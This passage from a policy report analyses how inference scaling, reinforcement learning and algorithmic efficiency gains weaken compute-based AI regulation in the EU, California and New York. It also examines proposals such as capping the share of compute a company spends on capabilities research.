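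Much of the gain comes from that extra length. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the earlier Sonnet model that he took to be its starting point. He separated the improvement at equal answer length from the improvement that came with more tokens:

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
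|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens as the starting model's answers. The comparison covers only one early model, and the effects of reinforcement learning and extra tokens are hard to separate, because the model needed reinforcement learning to make good use of the extra tokens.

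### More compute per question

Users can also spend more on a question without any further training. They can let the model reason for longer, have several agents divide up a task, or ask the same question many times and keep the best answer. If each independent try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each try, it has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries and a 92% chance in fifty. More tries don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem. Someone also has to recognise the right answer, which is easy for code with tests and hard for a business plan.

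The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising an agent's limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. The latest models reached higher scores with more than 100 million tokens. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, newer models gained more from high token limits than older ones did.

Results like these usually form a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, so each equal gain takes ten times as much compute as the last. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that asking a model the same question repeatedly can produce a similar line. The line alone therefore doesn't show how much better a reasoning model is than brute force.

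### How far inference can replace training

Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two uses of compute, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective scale-up = pretraining scale-up + 0.7 × inference scale-up

By this rule, using ten times as much inference compute improves performance about as much as using five times as much pretraining compute (10^0.7). *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, where Barnett works, gives almost the same ratio: a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute (10^1.4) to perform equally well.

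Inference compute can replace training compute only up to a point. MIRI found that performance stops improving beyond a certain number of tokens, although that number has grown over time. Models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget, so the best results still needed both kinds of compute. Larger models gained more from each extra token on long, hard tasks, while smaller models gained more on easy ones. Inference is therefore a poorer substitute for training when tasks are harder, and those tasks probably include many of the ones that worry regulators most.

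Developers who expect heavy inference may also train differently. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that when one budget covers both training and repeated sampling, the best choice is a smaller model trained on much more text than the usual Chinchilla advice recommends. Halving the parameters and doubling the training tokens leaves training compute unchanged but halves the compute needed to generate each token. A threshold based on training compute doesn't distinguish the two models, even though the smaller one can generate twice as many reasoning tokens with the same inference compute.

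### The cost of a million answers

At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a model that uses 10¹¹ parameters per token and writes 10⁵ tokens to answer a question needs 2×10¹⁶ FLOP per answer. The table also shows the case where the model writes 10,000 times as many tokens. The calculations assume that H100s reach 10% of their peak speed and leave out the extra work of handling long texts.

| Use | Compute (FLOP) | Hardware and time |
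|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 2×10¹⁶ | 1 H100 for 200 seconds |
| A million ordinary answers | 2×10²² | 750 H100s for three days |
| One answer with 10,000 times the tokens | 2×10²⁰ | 8 H100s for three days |
| A million answers with 10,000 times the tokens | 2×10²⁶ | 23 million H100s for a day |

A million ordinary answers use only one five-hundredth of the compute in the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, which counts only training. A small group could produce one very long answer if the model can split the work into parallel attempts. Producing it as a single chain of reasoning at 50 tokens a second would take more than seven months. Giving such an answer to a million people a day would require more chips than the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

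### Ord's argument about governance

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that a shift from pretraining to inference could break the system of training thresholds. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU threshold, uses 10,000 times the normal inference and performs like one trained with 10²⁷, far above it. (His rule of thumb gives about 6×10²⁶.) If a regulator counted inference toward the threshold, the same model would fall above or below it depending on how people used the model.

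Some of the other effects Ord describes would help governments. If a new capability needs 100 times as much inference, the developer's chips can apply it to only 1% as many tasks at release. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers, which would give researchers and officials time to study them. Stolen or openly released models would be less valuable to anyone who had to pay for that much inference. But someone who wanted only a few answers, perhaps about a biological weapon, could still afford them.

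Inference can also be distributed across many locations. Ord expects it to spread across more companies and smaller data centres, which would make customer checks, data centre monitoring and export controls less effective.

The situation changes if developers use heavy inference to train the next model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. A network suggested moves, and a search program ran it thousands of times to find better ones. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search program's choices, and repeated the process with the improved network. After 40 days, the network played at about the level of a human professional without the search, and with the search it played far better than any human.

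If this worked for language models, a company could make its best model much more capable without outsiders knowing. The EU counts inference used during training towards its threshold, but Ord says the resulting duties apply only once the company puts the model on the EU market.

In the October revision of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) made the milder claim that inference "complicates" training thresholds. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be large ones. He also noted that no laboratory was yet known to have made AlphaGo Zero's method work for language models. MIRI's results support this milder claim, since extra inference narrowed the gap between small and large training runs but did not produce the top scores by itself.

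### How much reinforcement learning buys

Ord also doubts that reinforcement learning can keep producing large gains. *How Well Does RL Scale?* starts from two charts of AIME scores that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

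The second line is about half as steep. Because the axis is logarithmic, reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten to produce the same gain, so matching a 100-fold increase in inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's chart for its next reasoning model, o3, a 10,000-fold increase raises the score from about 26% to 88%, which roughly fits this estimate.

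Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as its predecessor. Ord estimates that an equivalent improvement would need 1,000 times as much inference compute or a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. Scaling up reinforcement learning was still worthwhile while it made up a tiny share of training, because it added little to the total compute. Grok 4 seems to have used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and at that level, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

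In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord explains why reinforcement learning is inefficient. In pretraining, the model learns about 3 bits of information from each token for most of the run. In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, it learns at most 1 bit from an attempt that may run to 10,000 or even a million tokens. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning provides between a thousandth and a millionth as much information for the same compute.

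These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and some information is worth more than the rest, as knowing whether a proof is correct is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Graders can also give partial credit. Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow improvements. Epoch AI's later results are consistent with this, because the acceleration it found after reasoning models appeared was concentrated in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check automatically.

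### Replies and later evidence

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer answers useful, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI's charts contain few points and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes. In a separate study at much smaller scale, a better reinforcement learning algorithm more than doubled the slope. A similar improvement at the frontier would close the gap Ord found between reinforcement learning and inference.

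Epoch AI also argues that high inference costs don't last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at around a third of the cost. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. It cautions that small models distilled from larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, which may exaggerate the trend.

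A related dispute is whether AI agents improve only because users spend more on them. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, divided an agent's cost for a task by the time a person would need to do it. For the longest tasks o3 could manage, this came to about $350 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Ord warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and might be several times too high.

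Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that a rising cost per task may only mean that agents are doing bigger jobs. An agent that costs twice as much but does two days' work instead of one is just as economical. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, though it illustrates the point with invented data. If Redwood is right, inference costs slow AI less than Ord suggests, but running many agents on large jobs would still take a great deal of compute.

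Ord's 2025 papers also assumed that progress from pretraining had largely stalled. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling quickly again in 2026, so inference did not become the only way to turn more compute into better models. A hardware stall would bring conditions closer to those Ord assumed, except that compute for inference would also be scarce.

### Telling training from inference

Under the international agreement that Barnett describes, people could keep using existing models, so inspectors would need to distinguish training from inference. Reinforcement learning makes this difficult because much of it consists of running the model.

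For each token in an attempt, the model uses 2 FLOP per parameter to write it and about 6 to learn from it. Writing is therefore a quarter of the FLOP, but chips usually run less efficiently when writing. If they reach 10% of peak speed for writing and 30% for learning, the two stages take equal chip time. Developers often discard attempts at problems that the model always or never solves, because the model learns almost nothing from them. If they discard half of all attempts, writing takes two-thirds of the chip time, and this work is much the same as serving customers.

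Network traffic could still reveal reinforcement learning. A model serving customers can keep the same weights for weeks, whereas a model in training needs frequent updates. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about a terabyte, so repeated transfers between the chips that train the model and the chips that generate its outputs would be noticeable. A developer trying to hide these transfers could send compressed changes to the weights instead of the full set, or update them less often.

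It is unclear whether software classifiers could tell reinforcement learning from customer service. Their reported 95% accuracy comes from an easier task. Ansari explains that they separated AI training from other computing, using signs such as power draw, network traffic and memory use. Accuracy also falls when a developer spreads training across several cloud providers, and no published study gives a false-alarm rate for power monitoring.

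Barnett suggests that if inspectors couldn't trust such tools, states might have to show each other exactly what their chips were running. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off, but they would lose the benefits of the models they were allowed to use.

Heavy inference raises another problem for the agreement. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. Barnett says that if extra inference could make a permitted model dangerous, governments might have to monitor inference as well as training. But he adds that dangerous amounts of inference might need so much compute that only large, already monitored clusters could supply it.

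The worked example suggests that Barnett's second point is reassuring only for some uses. Generating millions of very long answers would need large clusters, but generating one needs only eight chips for three days. The point is therefore little reassurance if one answer is enough to cause serious harm.

### Inference during a hardware stall

A developer whose training runs had stopped growing could try to compensate by using more inference compute per answer. At MIRI's exchange rate, replacing one year of training compute growth at the recent fivefold rate would take about 9.5 times as much inference compute per answer (5^1.4). With a fixed stock of chips and no better methods, the developer could give only about a tenth as many answers after one year and a ninetieth as many after two. At some point, extra tokens would also stop improving the answers.

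More reinforcement learning wouldn't help much either. If a developer has divided its training compute equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and then uses the same total again on reinforcement learning alone, its reinforcement learning compute triples. By Ord's estimate, that improves performance about as much as letting the original model use 1.7 times as much inference. Larger gains would have to come from better methods. The extra training would also take up chips that could otherwise serve customers.

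A shortage would therefore limit how widely people could use a new capability, even after someone had developed it. At 50 tokens a second, one H100 can run about ten agents based on the model in the example. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could run about 200 million agents. If each agent needed 100 times as much compute to reach a new level of skill, the same chips could run only 2 million at the old speed. Moonshot had a milder version of this problem when it stopped accepting new Kimi K3 subscribers.

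Better methods would gradually make the capability more widely available. The 5- to 10-fold yearly fall in cost that Epoch AI reports is partly due to cheaper hardware. Dividing out a 1.49-fold yearly gain in hardware price-performance leaves a fall of about 3.4- to 6.7-fold a year. At that rate, a task that cost $50,000 when a model could first do it would cost about $1,100 to $4,400 two years later, if chip rental prices stayed the same.

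Higher rents would do much less to stop someone who wanted a single answer. At $2 per chip-hour, the eight-chip example costs about $1,100. If a shortage raised rents tenfold, the same run would still cost only about $11,000.

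## What efficiency gains do to rules set in compute

Better methods weaken a compute rule when they let a developer build a dangerous model with less compute than the rule's threshold. As of December 2026, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ FLOP in California. New York has adopted California's figure, but its law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as another state with a law on frontier models.

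### What the laws count

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Compute that counts | Clause on distilled models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Pretraining, synthetic data, fine-tuning and other work that raises capability before release | None, but synthetic data counts | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification | None | In force |
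| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Same as California | Removed in March 2026 | From January 2027 |

Above the EU line, a developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. The line is only a presumption, and Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* explains that the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its parameter count or dataset size. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU amended the Act in May 2026, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the main delay as affecting high-risk AI systems, which a different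 part of the law covers.

Whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro exceeds the EU threshold may depend on which compute is counted. By the usual rule of thumb, its pretraining took 9.7×10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. Post-training and synthetic data would need to add only about 3% to put it over. The rule of thumb isn't accurate to 3%, so nobody outside DeepSeek can tell from these figures whether the model exceeds the threshold.

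The EU also has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Companies often don't know the original figure. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives the substitutes: a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses a systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. (The guidelines use 10²³ as the mark of a general-purpose model.)

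A third of a model's pretraining compute is a lot for a modification. DeepSeek turned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 into a strong reasoning model with about 1.6×10²¹ FLOP of distillation, and would have needed some 700 times as much to reach a third of Qwen2.5's pretraining compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, also reports cases in which fine-tuning quickly changed what an open model could do with far less than a third of the compute.

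*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The heavier duties, including a published plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small company that somehow trained a model of this size would escape most of the law even without better algorithms.

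New York came closest to regulating distillation directly. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act signed in December 2025 covered developers who spent at least $5 million distilling a frontier model into a smaller one, and treated the smaller model as a frontier model too. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the March 2026 amendments removed this clause. The definition of a frontier model in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now mentions only compute.

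The clause would not have covered cheap distillation anyway. At $2 per chip-hour, the compute for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model cost about $3,000. At that price, $5 million buys roughly 2.7×10²⁴ FLOP, so the clause would mainly have covered companies making fairly large models.

### How quickly a fixed line erodes

If methods become *g* times as efficient each year, a capability that takes *C* FLOP to train today will take *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. It falls to some lower amount *L* after

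*t* = ln(*C*/*L*) / ln *g*

For *L*, consider sixteen H100s, which draw about 20 kilowatts before cooling and would cost around $280,000 a year to rent at $2 per chip-hour. At 40% of their peak speed, they deliver 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15×10⁷, or about 2×10²³ FLOP, in a year. The table starts from a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and uses three of the yearly rates from the estimates of algorithmic progress:

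| Years until the capability takes no more than | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EU threshold (10²⁵ FLOP) | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| A year on sixteen H100s (2×10²³ FLOP) | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| A year on one H100 (1.3×10²² FLOP) | 8.2 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

The small cluster still has to do the training, so its owner would have the model a year later than the table says.

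The legal thresholds fail much sooner than the physical ones. Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train. If efficiency tripled every year, a developer could match it with less than California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP after about 18 months. With a tenfold yearly gain it would take 8 months, and with a 60-fold gain less than 5. California's compute test would then not cover the new model, although a company using 10²⁶ FLOP would still need thousands of chips and would be easy to find. Lowering the legal threshold would not help with a sixteen-chip cluster that inspectors can't find.

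Training spread over many small clusters could cause that problem earlier. A threshold on total training compute would still apply to the combined run, which may be as large as ever, but each site could be too small for anyone to monitor. Barnett lists possible responses, including a limit on the memory of unmonitored clusters, a lower cap on their size, and help from internet providers or intelligence agencies in finding the traffic between them. Each would reduce privacy or cost money. Better algorithms make monitoring harder still, since a run that needs a tenth of the compute also needs about a tenth as many sites.

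### Why the rates may not hold that far down

The fall from 10²⁶ to 2×10²³ is about 500-fold, far less than the nearly 8,000-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues found in the compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro. But it is much less certain that the compute needed for the hardest abilities of a 10²⁶ model will fall as fast.

Scale dependence is one reason for doubt, because it would make each further reduction in compute harder than the last. Suppose, for illustration, that methods improve tenfold a year for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP but only twofold for runs of 10²³, with the logarithm of the gain changing evenly in between. The capability would then come within reach of the sixteen chips in 4.2 years, compared with 2.7 if the gain were tenfold at every scale and nine if it were twofold.

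Size itself could also be an obstacle. At the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that Chinchilla recommends, 10²⁶ FLOP can train a model of about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. The sixteen chips could train one of about 40 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. To match the larger model, the smaller one would have to fit the same abilities into less than a twentieth of the parameters and learn them from less than a twentieth of the text. Reasoning skills may survive this reduction better than factual knowledge. With the same compute, a developer can use more parameters only by training on even less text, or more text only by using even fewer parameters.

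The highest rates also include some savings from distillation, so a group without access to a strong teacher model would improve more slowly. But a group that can download a strong open model doesn't need to repeat that model's pretraining, so it could reach a given capability sooner than the table implies.

So the 1.5-year figure seems unlikely for a capability at today's frontier, unless the cluster's owner can build on someone else's model. The figures for threefold and tenfold gains are more plausible, but they depend on progress continuing at the old pace for several more years and on the savings carrying over to very small runs.

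### What changes if chips stop improving

The sixteen H100s in the table never get any faster, so the table already describes a world in which chips have stopped improving. To see what a stall changes, we need the opposite case, in which the same money buys more compute each year. If price-performance grows by a factor *h* each year, a small group's budget reaches the capability after

*t* = ln(*C*/*L*) / (ln *g* + ln *h*)

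where *L* is now the compute that the budget buys today. With *h* at the recent 1.49:

| Years until the budget for sixteen H100s is enough | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips keep improving | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Chips stop improving | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Chips stop improving and algorithms slow by a quarter | 7.4 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

The faster algorithms improve, the less a freeze in chip progress delays the small group. The delay is about 18 months if algorithms improve threefold a year, 5 months at tenfold, and 7 weeks at 60-fold.

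The last row allows for a less direct effect. Freezing the chips, as shown earlier, cut the growth of training compute from fivefold a year to 3.4-fold, about a quarter slower on a logarithmic scale. If experiment compute slowed by the same proportion, algorithmic progress would eventually slow by a quarter as well, according to the model used by Whitfill and colleagues. At threefold and above, this slowdown adds more delay than the loss of cheaper chips does. A regulator hoping that a stall will provide more time should therefore care mostly about whether algorithmic research needs growing compute, the more uncertain of the two effects.

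The delay also affects only groups with a fixed budget. A group that doubles its spending when chips stop getting cheaper makes up for nearly two years of lost price-performance gains.

### Who reaches a new capability first

Falling costs help large developers too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) combines cheaper hardware and better algorithms into one measure, the performance a developer gets for each dollar spent on training compute. When it rises, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it (the *access effect*), and a given budget buys a better model (the *performance effect*).

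A simple image classifier shows the access effect. Training one to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A student could then afford training that had recently required a research budget. But a company with $1,000 to spend could use the same improvements to build something better.

Pilz and colleagues describe who gains access to new capabilities over a series of efficiency gains. Large investors reach a new capability first, followed by companies with moderate budgets, and then by individuals and academic researchers. By the time the companies with moderate budgets reach it, the large investors may have found another. This holds for dangerous capabilities as well as useful ones.

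Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the interval before others catch up the "critical period". During this time, a government can learn about a danger from the leading developer and prepare. The developer might, for example, use its model to find and fix software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models. But preparation won't always work. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

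If the leader has *K* times the follower's budget and neither budget changes, the critical period lasts

ln *K* / (ln *g* + ln *h*)

If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips keep improving at the recent rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget is about 18 months behind. If chips stop improving, the lag grows to 25 months. When algorithms improve tenfold a year, a stall in chips lengthens the lag only from 10 months to 12. A stall therefore gives governments more warning about any particular capability, though often not much more.

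It also reduces what the leader can do with that time, so defenders end up with a smaller technical advantage. If methods improve threefold a year, the group with sixteen H100s would catch up with today's capability in 4.1 years. On recent trends the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so by then the leader would have about 75,000 times the effective compute that the capability originally took. That growth might well not last four years. If all growth in training compute stopped, the small group would need 5.7 years, but the leader would by then have only about 500 times as much.

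That advantage could shrink further. Pilz and colleagues describe a *performance ceiling*, where better training no longer makes a model more useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and since then the leaders have had little left to gain while everyone else has caught up. A hardware stall differs from such a ceiling if better methods keep improving the best models. But the calculation above assumes that *g* is the same for the frontier and for followers. If frontier progress depends mostly on larger runs, as Mertens and colleagues concluded, while followers keep getting more efficient through copying and distillation, a stall would have much the same effect as a ceiling, and the leaders would lose their lead.

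Real followers seem to be closer than the simple model predicts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained with about a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute. If chips keep improving at the recent rate, that ratio implies a lag of 2.6 years with a threefold annual efficiency gain and about 10 months with a 60-fold gain. DeepSeek estimated its own lag at three to six months. It may be understating the lag, and Grok 4 is only a rough stand-in for the frontier. The simple model also assumes that developers use only what they train themselves, but DeepSeek may have learned from American models and certainly drew on published methods. Both would shorten the lag, though leaders can lengthen it by keeping their best methods secret.

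### Hooker's case against thresholds

Whether legislators should use compute thresholds at all remains an open question. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the current ones are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker thinks the link between compute and risk keeps changing, and that a threshold fixed in law cannot keep up. Training compute also doesn't measure what a model gains at inference.

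Hooker's evidence includes small models that outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, an older model with more than 22 times as many parameters. The gap is smaller in training compute, which is what thresholds measure. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so Llama used roughly a fifth of Falcon's compute. A fivefold reduction can still bring a model under a threshold.

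A second objection is that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, so legislators have little basis for choosing 10²⁵ over 10²⁶. Hooker notes that neither the EU nor the US government justified its choice. When Hooker wrote, no model in use had crossed the US threshold. Grok 4 has since crossed it, so the threshold is no longer merely precautionary, but it still lacks a justification.

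Hooker also warns that FLOP is too loosely defined to regulate with, because developers will exploit whatever the definition leaves out. The EU and California have since addressed part of this problem by listing what counts. The DeepSeek example suggests that some cases still depend on the details of the definition. Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with one that adjusts automatically to cover a top percentage of each year's models, and combine compute with other measures of risk.

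### Heim and Koessler's defence

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) agree that compute is a crude measure of risk, but defend it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The evaluations that follow should determine what precautions a developer has to take. On this view, a threshold that catches some harmless models does limited damage, because the regulator can release their developers from further duties after the evaluations.

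Their main argument is practical. A developer knows the training compute in advance, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model. Tests of what a model can do are better evidence of risk, but nobody can run them until the model exists. The number of users is unknown until release. Training with more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares small companies and universities.

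Heim and Koessler also think that thresholds are hard to evade, because using less compute generally produces a weaker model. That is true for a fixed method, but much less so for a developer who can distil a stronger model or rely on heavy inference. They wrote before reasoning models made these methods so prominent. They also recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because post-training then took so little. Now that reinforcement learning can take far more, California's choice to count both pretraining and post-training looks better.

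Heim and Koessler acknowledge that better algorithms weaken compute thresholds, but expect this to happen gradually. Whether it is gradual enough depends on how fast legislators work. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a little over two years later. In that time, a threefold yearly efficiency gain would have cut the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold, and a tenfold yearly gain would have cut it more than a hundredfold.

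The defence is therefore persuasive for finding the most capable models, since a developer at the frontier has strong reason to use a lot of compute and will usually exceed the threshold. It is weak for keeping a particular capability under regulation, because a developer content with last year's capabilities may soon be able to match them with compute below the threshold.

### Which way to move the threshold

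*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends pairing any threshold with a way to update it, and both the EU and California have one. The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10²⁵ figure as algorithms and hardware improve. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

It isn't obvious whether a compute threshold should go up or down. Heim and Koessler give better algorithms as a reason to lower it. The reasons to raise it are that cheaper compute brings more developers above a fixed threshold each year, and that experience may show that models just above it are harmless. The right level also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with an attack.

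California has largely chosen a relative standard. SB 53 requires the department to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which implies raising the compute threshold while training runs grow. The department must also consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check, which favours compute over tests of capability. In the law's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risks and require new legislation. The EU's test is also partly relative, since it depends on whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

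If hardware progress stalled, so that the largest runs stopped growing and chips stopped getting cheaper, a regulator would have less reason to raise the threshold, because fewer new developers would cross it each year. The regulator would still have reason to lower it for as long as algorithms improved. A fixed threshold would still cover the leading developers, but increasingly capable models would appear below it.

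Lowering the compute threshold works only for a while. To keep it tied to a fixed capability, the EU would have to lower it from 10²⁵ to 10²³ FLOP in about four years if efficiency tripled each year, or in two if it rose tenfold each year. At 40% of peak speed and $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²³ FLOP costs about $140,000, compared with $14 million for one of 10²⁵. The EU's guidelines also begin to treat models as general-purpose at 10²³ FLOP, so the EU would then presume systemic risk in almost every general-purpose model.

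## Rules that reach algorithms: research compute, research limits and measured capability

Some of the most capable models may already fall below the legal thresholds. In December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Faisal reports that some of these models advanced the frontier. If the figure includes all the compute that California's law counts, those models are below the state's threshold. Lowering the threshold would help for a few years at most, so several researchers and companies have proposed rules that target algorithmic progress more directly. Some would limit research compute or the research itself, and others would limit what the finished models can do.

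### Capping research compute

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would let companies own as many chips as they like, but limit the share that works on making models more capable. Both belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Their cap depends on audited accounts of what the chips are doing:

1. **Logging.** The company records every job in GPU-hours, with the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, it also records the code and data. For inference, it notes the model and whether the answers feed into later training.
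2. **Classification.** The company converts its different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs. "Capabilities" work includes experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that supports these. Work that improves both safety and capability counts as capabilities work.
3. **Disclosure.** The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of its other research projects, perhaps 30, chosen in proportion to their compute.
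4. **Verification.** An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

The random sample would expose large-scale mislabelling but could miss smaller amounts. If 10% of the compute labelled as other research really goes to capabilities work, the chance that a sample of 30 projects includes at least one mislabelled project is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. If only 2% does, the chance is 45%. Someone also has to recognise the sampled project as capabilities work.

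Dean and Larsen illustrate the cap with an imaginary company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer answers that feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count towards the cap, so capabilities work falls from 66% to 20%. In their blog post of the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) discuss a tighter cap of 15%. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up a more durable policy. They are "not very confident" in any particular detail.

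A simple calculation gives a similar delay. Reducing research's share of compute from 66% to 15% cuts research compute 4.4-fold. A company whose total compute grows fourfold a year would regain its old level of research compute after ln 4.4 / ln 4 years, or about 13 months.

A hardware stall would make the effect of the same cap last much longer. In the earlier example of frozen chips, factories add the same number of chips every year. A company whose compute grew in line with the total stock would need about five and a half years to regain its old level, and it would never regain it if the stock were fixed.

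The cap also limits AI labour. Companies could otherwise make up for lost experiments by running more AI researchers, but those researchers use internal inference, which counts towards the same 15%. If AI agents did all the research, labour and experiments would both shrink 4.4-fold. In the production function from the section on research compute, research effort would then shrink by the same factor, whatever the elasticity of substitution. Companies could still hire people and choose experiments that need less compute. About half of the innovations that Barnett studied could have been developed on eight H100s, so progress might slow by less than the cut in compute.

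Because the 15% limit scales with a company's compute, it also allows large companies far more research than small ones. A company with ten times as many chips as a rival could use 1.5 times the rival's entire stock for research and still comply. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, instead recommends a hard limit on total research compute, with a progressive tax below it. Companies could not raise that limit by buying more chips, but regulators would have to choose the number, and better algorithms would let companies do more research with the same compute.

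Dean and Larsen concede that their basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have a strong reason to evade a cap. They worry most about research on chips outside the company's accounts and capabilities work labelled as something else. Both could happen without anyone deliberately lying, since it is hard to define what counts as "capabilities". Executives could also deceive the auditor, or staff could deceive the executives.

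Dean and Larsen think further safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry legal liability, perhaps through financial disclosures.

### Restricting the research itself

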